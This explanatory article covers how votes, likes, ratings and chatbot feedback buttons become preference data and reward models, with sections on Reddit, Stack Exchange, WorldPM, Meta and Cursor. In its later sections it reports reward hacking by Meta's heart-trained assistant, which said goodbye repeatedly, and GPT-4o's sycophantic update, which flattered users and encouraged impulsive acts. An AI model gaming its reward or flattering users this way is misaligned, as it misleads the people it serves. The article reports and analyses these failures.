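# Votes, likes and ratings as AI training data: licensing, consent and platform control

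## What a human reaction is and how it reaches an AI model

A reaction is a recorded judgement or choice that a person makes about content. Examples include an upvote on a forum post, a like, a star rating, a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, and the acceptance of code that an AI tool suggests. Websites collected reactions long before chatbots existed, mainly to decide which posts to show first. AI developers now also use them to train models to give the answers people prefer. This training is one method of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people want.

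The people who react, the companies that store their reactions and the companies that train models are often different parties with different interests. Platforms such as Reddit, a network of discussion forums, sell access to some of this data, keep some of it to themselves and try to stop outsiders from collecting it without permission. What each party may do depends on contracts, privacy law and what courts will enforce.

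### Deliberate reactions and by-products of use

Research on search engines and recommender systems distinguishes explicit feedback, which a person gives on purpose, from implicit feedback, which the system infers from ordinary use. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) lists viewing, selecting, saving and forwarding as typical implicit signals. Explicit feedback takes some effort, but it can express dislike, whereas systems usually treat implicit feedback as a sign of approval. The distinction is less clear for users, who may deliberately save a video to get more like it even though the platform classes saving as implicit feedback.

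People who use AI products produce data as a by-product when they copy an answer, click a link in it or accept a code suggestion. Deliberate feedback is scarcer. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Clicks on links, which search engines rely on, are also very rare in chat windows, so the researchers looked for subtler signals. They paid 59 crowdworkers to question language models about topics from Wikipedia while software recorded, about ten times a second, the position of the mouse and, through the webcam, where on the screen the worker was looking. In about half of the tasks, the workers also chose between two answers.

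Models given only the text of the question and answers predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the team selected the 50 most useful measurements using the whole dataset, including the test cases. A small group of workers also did most of the tasks. Still, mouse movements apparently contain some information about preference that the text lacks.

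People also react in words, by telling a chatbot that it got something wrong, but researchers disagree about how useful these comments are. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took such comments from two collections of chat logs. Using their content improved a model on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, think the comments are more useful than that. They had models revise flawed answers with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, including the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. An AI judge comparing the two revisions often picked the one that left the problem unfixed, which may explain some of the earlier disappointing results.

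The measure of a "fix" agreed only weakly with human checkers on real conversations. Revising one answer on the spot is also an easier test than training a model on thousands of complaints. And about half of the complaints were useless for general training because they expressed one person's wishes. For instance, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan.

### The path of one upvote

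Suppose someone on a Reddit baking forum asks why their bread comes out dense. Someone else replies that the dough didn't rise long enough, and a reader upvotes the reply. Reddit adds the vote to its reaction log, an internal record of who made each reaction, to what, and when. Outsiders rarely see such logs. *Cura* (2023), a study of how to curate social media feeds, used votes from accounts that had opted to make them public. Each vote in that dataset came with a username, a time and the name of the forum.

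The vote then changes the item's public score, which on Reddit is upvotes minus downvotes. *What Is Reddit?* gives the example of a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, which has a score of 8; each user has one vote per post and may change it later. A score partly reflects exposure, because a higher score moves a post up the page, where more people see it and can vote for it. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) describes this as a "rich get richer" effect.

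Outside software can read the score through Reddit's API (application programming interface). PRAW, a Python library for using that API, has one field for the score and another for the share of votes that are upvotes. If both numbers are exact, they reveal the number of upvotes and downvotes. For example, a score of 8 with 75% upvotes can only mean 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) pointed this out when Reddit was said to display true scores. By the time of *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019), researchers treated both numbers as noisy because Reddit blurs them to hinder vote manipulation. That team requested each post's upvote share ten times and took the average.

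The API is only one way for a developer to get a platform's posts and scores. The developer may receive the same data under a data licence, a contract that lets an AI developer use a platform's data, usually for money. Fortune (2024) reported that the licences Reddit signed in January 2024 had a total value of $203 million. A developer may also scrape the site, which means automatically collecting data from its web pages, with or without permission.

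Next the developer turns scores into preference data, a record of which of two or more answers people judged better. The basic unit is the preference pair, which is one prompt with two answers, one marked as preferred. The question about dense bread becomes the prompt. If the reply about the short rise has a score of 212 and another reply has a score of 9, the first becomes the preferred answer and the second the rejected one. The reader's upvote is one of several hundred, and the pair would be the same without it. A single vote matters only if it decides which of two closely scored replies ranks higher, or lifts a reply over a threshold the developer has set.

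Star ratings go through a similar conversion. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a simple method that pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. This step loses a good deal of detail. Some early projects asked people to mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer, then recorded only which answer they preferred before training. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

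The developer uses many thousands of pairs to train a reward model, which takes a piece of text and returns a number estimating how much people would like it. Training adjusts the reward model until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has voted on. Developers build it because an assistant in training produces far more text than people could read.

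The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the same two stages, usually starting from choices made by crowdworkers. The method suits problems where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can recognise the better of two. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the same pairs.

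The resulting assistant answers questions about bread a little more like the forum's popular replies. It may pick up their faults as well as their strengths. Lambert lists wordiness and flattery of the user among the habits that preference data can pass on to a model. Lambert and colleagues add that developers have seldom released their reward models or opened them to rigorous testing, so outsiders can rarely inspect how the preferences of many people become a single number.

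### Votes as a filter: WebText

Reddit votes shaped language models before anyone used them to train reward models for chatbots. In 2019 Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a language model trained on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages. OpenAI wanted better text than a raw crawl of the web, but checking pages by hand would have been expensive. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the company instead took the links in all Reddit posts up to December 2017 that had a score of three or more. It then removed duplicates, Wikipedia pages and pages not in English. OpenAI never released WebText, but EleutherAI, an open research group, built a public dataset called *OpenWebText2* by applying the same threshold to posts from 2005 to April 2020.

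The filter used the score of the post that carried the link, though people often give the threshold as "three karma". On Reddit, karma more often means the running total on a user's profile, which, Android Authority explains, only roughly tracks the votes the user's posts receive.

This was a much cruder use of votes than RLHF. A handful of Reddit users decided whether a page got into the training text, and among the pages that did, one with a score of 3 counted as much as one with a score of 3,000. The voters were judging whether a link was worth sharing, which has little to do with how an assistant should talk, and they never compared two answers to the same question. But they did select pages as an editor would, without being paid.

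### Public scores, single events and personal records

The reaction log contains far more information than the public score. The form in which a developer gets the data determines what the data is useful for and whom it might expose.

A public score is the least revealing form of reaction. A score of 8 is enough to filter web pages or rank two replies, but it does not show who voted, whether the votes came in over a year or, suspiciously, within a minute, or whether a few very active people cast most of them. On Reddit, a small group often casts most of the votes. In the sample of nearly two million votes that *Cura* used, the most active 10% of users had cast 86% of the votes.

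A single event records one reaction, when it was made and what it was made to, but does not name the person who made it. X, formerly Twitter, publishes such events for Community Notes, a programme in which users write notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes. One rating copied in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2025) shows that at 20:22:11 UTC on 10 September 2025 somebody marked a note as helpful and ticked a box to say it was clear. With such events, a developer could discard a burst of automated votes, or compare two replies only over the hours when both were visible. Reddit does not publish the times of votes.

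The X entry also contains a long code that stands for the rater. If the same code appears on every rating by that person, anyone can sort the ratings by code and reassemble the person's history, which reveals a good deal about them even without a name. Records linked to a person in this way are the most valuable form of the data, and Community Notes depends on them. As Mohammadi et al. (2026) explain, the system places raters along a spectrum of opinion according to their past ratings, and it counts a note as helpful only if enough people with opposing viewpoints approve of it. This rule could not work with vote totals alone. An AI developer could similarly use linked records to favour answers that people of different outlooks like, limit the weight of very active voters, or fit an assistant to one person's taste.

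The privacy risk grows with the value of the data. Princeton's *Data Collection Details*, a notice to volunteers who share their X archives with researchers, lists the contents of an archive, which include the text of every post the person has liked, the time of each note rating, and a file of interests that names television shows, celebrities and sports teams. Likes can also suggest that a person has an illness or supports a political party. European law counts any information relating to an identified or identifiable person as personal data, and replacing a name with a code does not necessarily change that. A company needs a legal ground to use personal data, such as consent or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows use without consent but is subject to a balancing test and to the person's right to object.

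According to ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy*, Reddit promises never to license non-public content or reveal private account information such as browsing history, and it forbids licensees to use its content to identify people. This suggests, but does not prove, that licensees receive scores and not individual voting histories.

### Users, platforms, developers and vendors

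The user supplies the reaction, usually for free, after accepting the platform's terms of service, the contract that governs use of the site. The platform stores the reaction and decides what to show, sell or withhold. The AI developer trains the model. One company can be both platform and developer. OpenAI, for example, sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better, which lets it collect preference data without another company's platform.

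The fourth party is the vendor, a company that pays annotators to compare answers on a developer's behalf. Lambert says a typical contract runs for about six weeks, with data arriving in weekly batches, and a smaller one costs around $500,000. Vendors tend to favour large or famous customers, and their standard terms often prohibit the buyer from releasing the results openly. Unlike forum voters, who mostly judge replies that people wrote for one another, the annotators judge answers from the model in training or a closely related one. Such data generally works better for RLHF than judgements of text from elsewhere.

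Developers can also use AI feedback at this stage, which means preference labels made by an AI model instead of people. Many newcomers do so because human data is expensive and hard to organise. The balance of human and AI labels in the leading developers' training is not publicly known.

The open questions are who controls reactions and whether that control matters for alignment. The first depends on what platforms may sell or withhold, what users can forbid, and what the law will enforce. The second depends on whether paid annotators and AI feedback can supply equally good preference data. If they can, a platform that withholds its votes mostly just loses income. Otherwise, the companies with the largest reaction logs have some influence over who can align a model well, and to whose preferences.

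## How forum votes are turned into a reward model

Forum votes can supply preference pairs for training a reward model only when a question has at least two answers with different numbers of votes. That rules out much of any forum. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from programming to physics. Most questions there had only one reply, and many replies had no upvotes. The person who asked a question can also accept an answer, which Wang and colleagues counted as one extra upvote.

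### The Bradley-Terry formula

In the dense bread example, the reply with a score of 212 gives the short rise as the cause, and the reply with a score of 9 might give the flour. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a number instead of predicting the next word. Partway through training, it might give 1.2 to the reply about the rise and 0.4 to the reply about the flour.

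The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns these numbers into a probability. If r0 and r1 are the reward model's scores for two answers, the probability that people prefer answer 0 is

P = sigmoid(r0 − r1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r0 − r1))

The gap here is 0.8, so the reward model gives the reply about the rise a 69% chance of being the preferred one. Training then compares this probability with the votes. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. The reply about the rise did win, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the reply about the flour had won, the winner would have had a probability of only 0.31, and the loss would have been 1.17. A model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on every pair. (It is a coincidence that this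 matches the probability above.)

After each batch of pairs, the training algorithm adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss. The lower the probability the model gave to a pair's winner, the more that pair influences the adjustment. In the example, the pull towards a wider gap has a strength of 0.31. If the flour reply had won, the pull would have been in the opposite direction, with a strength of 0.69. A pair whose winner already has a probability of 99% changes almost nothing.

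The probability and the loss depend only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same results as 1.2 and 0.4, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. If voters favoured one kind of reply in 69% of many similar pairs, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of 0.8. A well-trained reward model therefore estimates how often voters would prefer one answer to another.

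The formula does not account for the size of a win, so a reply that wins by 212 to 9 gets the same label as one that wins by 10 to 9. *VPO* (2024), a training method, uses both vote counts to compute a target probability for each pair, so a narrow win can count for less than a large one. Most developers keep the simpler version. In October 2026, Driss, Frick and colleagues still trained their reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*.

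### Preference model pre-training

Public archives of forum posts contain millions of votes. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tried to use these votes to get better results from paid comparisons. They added a stage called preference model pre-training ("preference model" is another name for a reward model). A language model trained first on ordinary text, then on millions of pairs from public websites, and finally on a small set of comparisons made for the task.

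The team prepared 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. For Reddit, the team chose forums that it thought had good content, removed comments by bots, and preferred the comment with more upvotes in each pair. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that undid suspected vandalism rather than from votes, and the team used the repaired text as the preferred version.

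For Stack Exchange it used a coarser scale. It scored each answer as the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded to the nearest whole number, and added one point if the asker had accepted the answer. Answers with 5 and 10 upvotes both score 3 before any acceptance point, so they could form a pair only if the asker had accepted one of them. An answer with 11 upvotes scores 4.

The extra stage helped most when task-specific data was scarce. With 500 pairs, it clearly raised accuracy in models above about a billion parameters. The benefit was smaller with 5,000 pairs. It helped even when the later task, such as judging summaries of articles, had little in common with the forums.

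Two further results suggest that the exact ranking of forum answers matters less than one might expect. Askell and colleagues got better results when they used each pair only to teach that one answer was "good" and the other "bad". This raised later accuracy by about 5 points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They suspect that a model which has learned a forum's detailed ranking must partly unlearn it when the new task ranks things differently. They also found that they could still use votes to pick the good example but replace the less popular Reddit comment in each pair with text from a language model. This version did better on two later tasks that included machine-written text, and had mixed results on ethics questions.

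### The Stanford dataset and its timing rule

Upvotes favor earlier comments, which have more time to collect them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built from Reddit in 2022, partly corrects for this. In each pair of comments, the preferred one must have the higher score and must not be the older of the two, according to the dataset's Hugging Face page, *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*. The dataset has 385,000 pairs from 18 forums on subjects from cooking to law.

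Suppose a comment posted at nine in the morning has a score of 60 and one posted at noon has a score of 40. The morning comment may have scored higher only because more people saw it, so the team leaves the pair out. If the scores are reversed, the noon comment has won despite being posted later, so the team treats it as preferred. One line on the page reverses this rule, and *Data Checklist* (2024), a study that tests datasets for hidden flaws, repeats the error. The data shows that the winning comment is never the earlier one, because the field that records how many seconds after the losing comment it appeared is never negative.

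The team also required a score of at least 10 for the post and 2 for each comment, and excluded comments by moderators and the post's author. It chose forums where people value answers for being helpful and at least partly objective. A model trained on the resulting data picked the preferred comment in 72–73% of unseen pairs, with accuracy ranging from 65% to 80% depending on the forum.

Researchers still use the dataset, as in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). A larger successor, Hugging Face's *SHP-2*, adds data from Stack Exchange.

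### WorldPM

Language models improve predictably with more text and parameters. Wang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, wanted to know whether reward models improve in the same way with more votes.

They first compared three websites by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit or Quora (a general question-and-answer site) and testing each version on five benchmarks. PPE-Human contains choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers. PPE-Objective has questions with known right answers. GPT-4 labelled most of RMB, and people checked its labels. RewardBench and RM-Bench cover chat, reasoning or code, and safety. Each test item offers two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes ArmoRM, an existing open reward model of similar size, for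 comparison.

| Training data | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, maths only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

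Stack Exchange did best of the three sites on every benchmark and beat ArmoRM on two of the five. Reddit votes predicted what chatbot users prefer little better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Reddit because the team drew pairs at random from replies with different net votes, so a comment could win just because it was posted first.

Cleaning the data can also improve accuracy considerably. One experiment used another reward model to filter the Quora data, removing every pair in which that model gave the less popular answer the higher score. Training on the remaining pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4%, and on RMB from 66.1% to 76.1%, about level with Stack Exchange. The same filter improved accuracy much less for Stack Exchange, perhaps because its moderators had already removed many poor answers.

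Wang and colleagues nevertheless decided against filtering, because a filter passes on the preferences of the model that does the filtering and because they think contradictory votes reflect real preferences. One of their arguments for this is weak. A model trained only on discarded Stack Exchange pairs chose the right answer on PPE-Objective about 36% of the time. Reversing its choices would have made it about as good as the others, which they take to mean that the discarded votes contain as much information as the rest. But the filter discards exactly the pairs that contradict its scores, so a model trained on them would learn roughly the reverse of those scores even if the votes had been random.

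#### Which tests improved with scale

For the main experiment, the team trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. The results differed by type of test.

Models of all three sizes improved steadily with more training pairs on adversarial tests, where the wrong answer looks good but contains a planted error, goes off topic or is incomplete. On objective tests, which covered coding, maths, knowledge and following instructions, only the largest model improved throughout. The smallest did not improve on any, and the middle one improved slightly on two but got worse on some harder ones. On subjective tests, where the labels were the preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4, more pairs did not help at any size.

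Oddly, the votes taught the models to spot errors but not to predict opinions, even though votes are themselves opinions. Answer length seems to be part of the explanation. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Its accuracy on the shorter winners then rose slowly while its accuracy on the longer ones stayed about the same, so it was relying less on length. Arena visitors and GPT-4, however, often favoured long and heavily formatted answers. When the team corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most subjective tests, but neither improved with more votes. The team has no firm explanation for that lack of improvement.

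#### Gains in later training

Like Anthropic's team, Wang and colleagues then further trained the vote-trained model on other preference data. They tried datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. They describe all three as human preference data, although GPT-4 rated the answers in the 100,000-comparison dataset.

The gains were largest with the smallest dataset. For the 72-billion-parameter model, training first on forum votes raised accuracy on a set of maths problems from 69.9% to 77.2%, and on a coding test from 60.8% to 69.3%. (The paper reports relative gains, so it lists the second as 14%.) Accuracy at predicting the choices of Arena visitors rose less, from 64.8% to 66.7%. With 800,000 comparisons, the three gains shrank to 3.7, 1.3 and 0.8 points. Some scores fell, including several on safety.

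Finally, the team used the reward model to train an assistant with RLHF. On Alibaba's internal tests, this assistant scored 7.9 points higher for code, 4.6 for creative writing and 1.1 for general questions than one whose reward model had not first been trained on forum votes. On two of the three public tests, the difference was negligible.

These results suggest that forum votes are useful but replaceable. A developer gains a lot from them if it has few comparisons of its own, but little if it already has 800,000. The areas where votes help also don't match those where developers need them. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, developers can increasingly check maths and code automatically. They depend on reward models mainly for matters of taste, where adding more votes did not make the reward model itself more accurate.

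### Whether narrow wins are useful

A difference of one or two votes may be due to chance, so training only on clear wins seems sensible, and the Hugging Face page recommends trying it. A model trained only on pairs of cooking answers where the winner had at least twice the loser's score did better on most unseen pairs, including close ones.

Wang and colleagues found that the vote margin made little difference on Stack Exchange. They sorted pairs by the difference in votes (1–2, 3–5, 6–10, and 11 or more) and trained a model on each group. All four models predicted the choices of Arena visitors with 62.3% to 63.1% accuracy. Their conclusion that the margin does not matter is slightly too strong, because the model trained on the narrowest wins scored 79.9% on RewardBench, against 84–86% for the others, though it scored best on RM-Bench.

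Research with paid annotators supports training on a mixture of clear and close comparisons. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained each reward model on 2,000 comparisons of summaries. The model trained on comparisons that divided the annotators did worst, but one trained on a mixture of clear and close cases did better than one trained on the clearest cases alone. They think clear cases often teach only superficial lessons, such as avoiding bad grammar. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also treats close pairs as difficult examples worth keeping, though an AI model rated the answers in that study.

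Vote margins on a forum are harder to interpret than disagreement among annotators. If 22 annotators split evenly between two summaries, the summaries are probably about equally good. If two forum answers score 2 and 1, they may also be about equally good, or it may be that hardly anyone read either one.

### What votes measure badly

The Stanford rule reduces the advantage of early comments but does not remove the effect of visibility. Readers can see a comment's score before they vote, and the Hugging Face page cites research from 2013 showing that a high score attracts further upvotes. A late comment that gets a few lucky votes can also benefit. A comment's score may therefore differ from the one the same readers would have given it if they had judged each comment separately.

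Length is a more ambiguous case, because longer answers often reflect more effort and voters may have good reason to like them. *Data Checklist* found that length alone gives some indication of which Reddit comment won, but that the text contains further information. A reward model can exaggerate the preference for longer answers. In the WorldPM experiments, the model's choices followed length more closely than the voters' did, especially early in training and in smaller models. When training on pairs alone carried over badly to new tasks, Askell and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a similar shortcut. They got better results by also training it to reproduce the preferred text.

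People also upvote posts for reasons that have little to do with whether they answer the question well. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.8 million texts with votes, prizes and editors' decisions attached, including posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange. On Reddit's forum for jokes, two of the best predictors of upvotes were whether a joke was easy to share and whether it had a surprising reveal. Those are reasonable grounds for upvoting a joke, but on a baking forum they could lead a pun to outscore the correct explanation. Training on that pair would teach the reward model to score the pun higher.

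Correctness is only loosely related to approval. The Hugging Face page warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that people may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Spangher and colleagues tried to predict which answers askers would accept on Stack Exchange's maths site. They measured the chance of ranking an accepted answer above an unaccepted one, where 0.5 equals guessing. Programs that checked for correctness reached at most 0.55, while written criteria, such as whether the argument was brief and clear and left no gaps, reached about 0.65. The programs may have scored low partly because informal proofs are hard to check automatically, or because most answers on the site are correct anyway. Votes do seem to carry some information about correctness, since WorldPM's largest model got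 better at maths from them, but it took millions of pairs.

Different communities also vote differently. According to the Hugging Face page, a model trained on cooking votes will predict votes on car advice poorly. Wang and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, because their maths-only model did as well on general benchmarks as one trained on all of Stack Exchange. The two findings are compatible, because Stack Exchange sites share a format and strict moderation, and a general benchmark doesn't test whether a model has learned a particular forum's customs. Forum voters also aren't necessarily typical of people in general. Reddit's users, for example, are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries.

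Some of what a community likes is hard to put into words. Spangher and colleagues compared models trained directly on people's choices with models given only scores on written criteria, such as whether a story builds tension. The criteria captured about 57% of what the direct model could predict for stories that Reddit users had voted on, and all of it for experts' lists of the best stories. The difference remained after the team corrected for dozens of irrelevant signals, such as the time of day a story was posted. It is unclear whether the unexplained part is good taste or local habit. Either way, a developer who replaced the voters with an AI judge and a list of criteria would lose that part.

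### What a reaction log could correct

If a reaction log records when each vote was cast, a developer can compare two replies using only the votes cast while both were visible, which can reverse the result. Suppose a reply posted at nine in the morning gets 60 upvotes by noon, when a second reply appears. During the afternoon, the morning reply gets another 25 upvotes and the noon reply gets 40. The morning reply leads 85 to 40 in the public scores, but the noon reply leads 40 to 25 in the afternoon votes. The Stanford rule would discard this pair because the older reply has the higher public score.

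Even that count may be biased against the noon reply, since the morning reply probably appeared above it all afternoon. To correct for position, the developer would also need to know what the site displayed to each reader, which a log of votes does not record. The developer can still use the log to reconstruct the score at the time of each vote and estimate how much a high score attracts further votes.

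A developer that knows who voted could also count only the votes of people who voted on both replies, which comes closer to a real comparison than two totals from different groups. It could remove accounts that always vote together. Lambert and colleagues point out that people's preferences change, so the developer could also give recent votes more weight than votes from ten years ago.

Developers can make some of these repairs without a log. Driss and colleagues gave each training pair a weight, and adjusted the weights so that a reward model trained on the weighted pairs did better on a small set of trusted comparisons. They used about 155,000 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). On unseen science, maths and coding comparisons, the resulting model's loss was 15% lower than that of a model trained on the same votes with equal weights. The method can also reduce the influence of votes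 by bots. It requires trusted comparisons but not the voters' identities.

Internal logs would not help where voters sincerely prefer the joke, the longer answer or the confident mistake. None of these teams trained a reward model on such logs from Reddit or Stack Exchange, so the size of any improvement is a guess. It may be modest on Stack Exchange, where plain vote totals already work fairly well. The improvement would probably be larger on Reddit, because its public scores did worse and its older comments have a large advantage.

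## Reactions collected inside AI products

A company that runs its own chatbot or coding tool does not have to buy reactions from a forum, because its users judge its model's answers as they work. The company also has the full log of reactions, including the conversation before each one. But few users react, and those who do may be rewarding something other than a good answer.

### From a button to a training label

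Some chatbots offer more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Meta AI users can press and hold a message to add a heart. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each request, and Lambert says these companies use the customer's choice in RLHF.

When a user chooses between two answers, developers can use the choice directly as a preference pair. A thumbs-up or a heart applies to one answer, with nothing to compare it to, so developers train a reward model to predict whether an answer will get the reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy this loses. They took a public dataset of paired comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at picking winners than one trained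 on whole pairs, and the gap almost closed above 100,000 examples. Real thumbs data is probably worse, because the people who labelled this dataset had seen both answers.

The buttons also limit what users can express. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of ChatGPT users, found that people mostly gave feedback about how well the system performed. Social or ethical concerns were the least common motive. Users gave feedback alone, on one answer at a time, and could not change it afterwards.

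### Heart reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues at Meta looked for a reaction that indicated lasting satisfaction. They checked which reactions on a new user's first day were associated with still using Meta AI in the second week. Users whose rate of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up. This does not show that earning hearts keeps users, because people who already like a product may both give more hearts and stay longer.

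Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages. The team assembled a million examples, oversampling hearted messages to make up 10% of the set. Collecting those 100,000 hearted messages at the natural rate would require about 100 million messages, which few developers could collect. The resulting reward model took up to ten turns of conversation as input and estimated the chance of a heart. Given a random pair of answers, one hearted and one not, it scored the hearted one higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the team considered it useful only for tone and style.

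The team therefore combined the reward model for hearts with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on annotators' comparisons. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The assistant wrote four answers to each prompt, the relevant reward model picked the best, and training made similar answers more likely. The team kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and trained three versions of the assistant with different weights for hearts. It then randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

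| | No heart signal | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is solid, but the smaller one is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for Bradley-Terry scores. A gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the version without hearts about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but not dramatic loss.

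The last row of the table shows reward hacking, in which training raises a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. People often give a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

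The assistant also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, so the 28% increase is weak evidence that the assistant got better at answering questions. Hearts were chosen because they were linked to users returning, but the live test counted hearts rather than returning users. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a response for being likely to get a heart only when its helpfulness score is also high.

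### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a similar problem with a model it had already released. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

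OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weight of the thumbs signal or a comparison with a model trained without it, so it is unknown how much the signal contributed.

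In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Timing is a weakness of rating buttons because someone who asks whether to quit their job can rate the answer within seconds, long before they know whether the advice was good.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead on the strength of the user results. Thumbs ratings had helped cause the sycophancy, so a trial that relied on them was unlikely to reveal it. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good.

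Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still finds the signal useful, mainly because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. One compromise would be to use thumbs-down clicks to find faults and give thumbs-up clicks little weight in training.

Researchers also disagree about how far feedback training causes sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that one study found sycophancy in models that had not yet had such training, but that the result did not hold for OpenAI's models. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. A model may do so because the objection strongly influences it or because it was never confident in the answer.

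### Accepted and rejected code

Programmers have less reason to accept a code suggestion out of politeness, since they have to work with the code afterwards. The code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company trains on these choices in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day.

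Someone must still decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. This rule counts a good suggestion as rejected if the programmer spends eleven seconds reading it.

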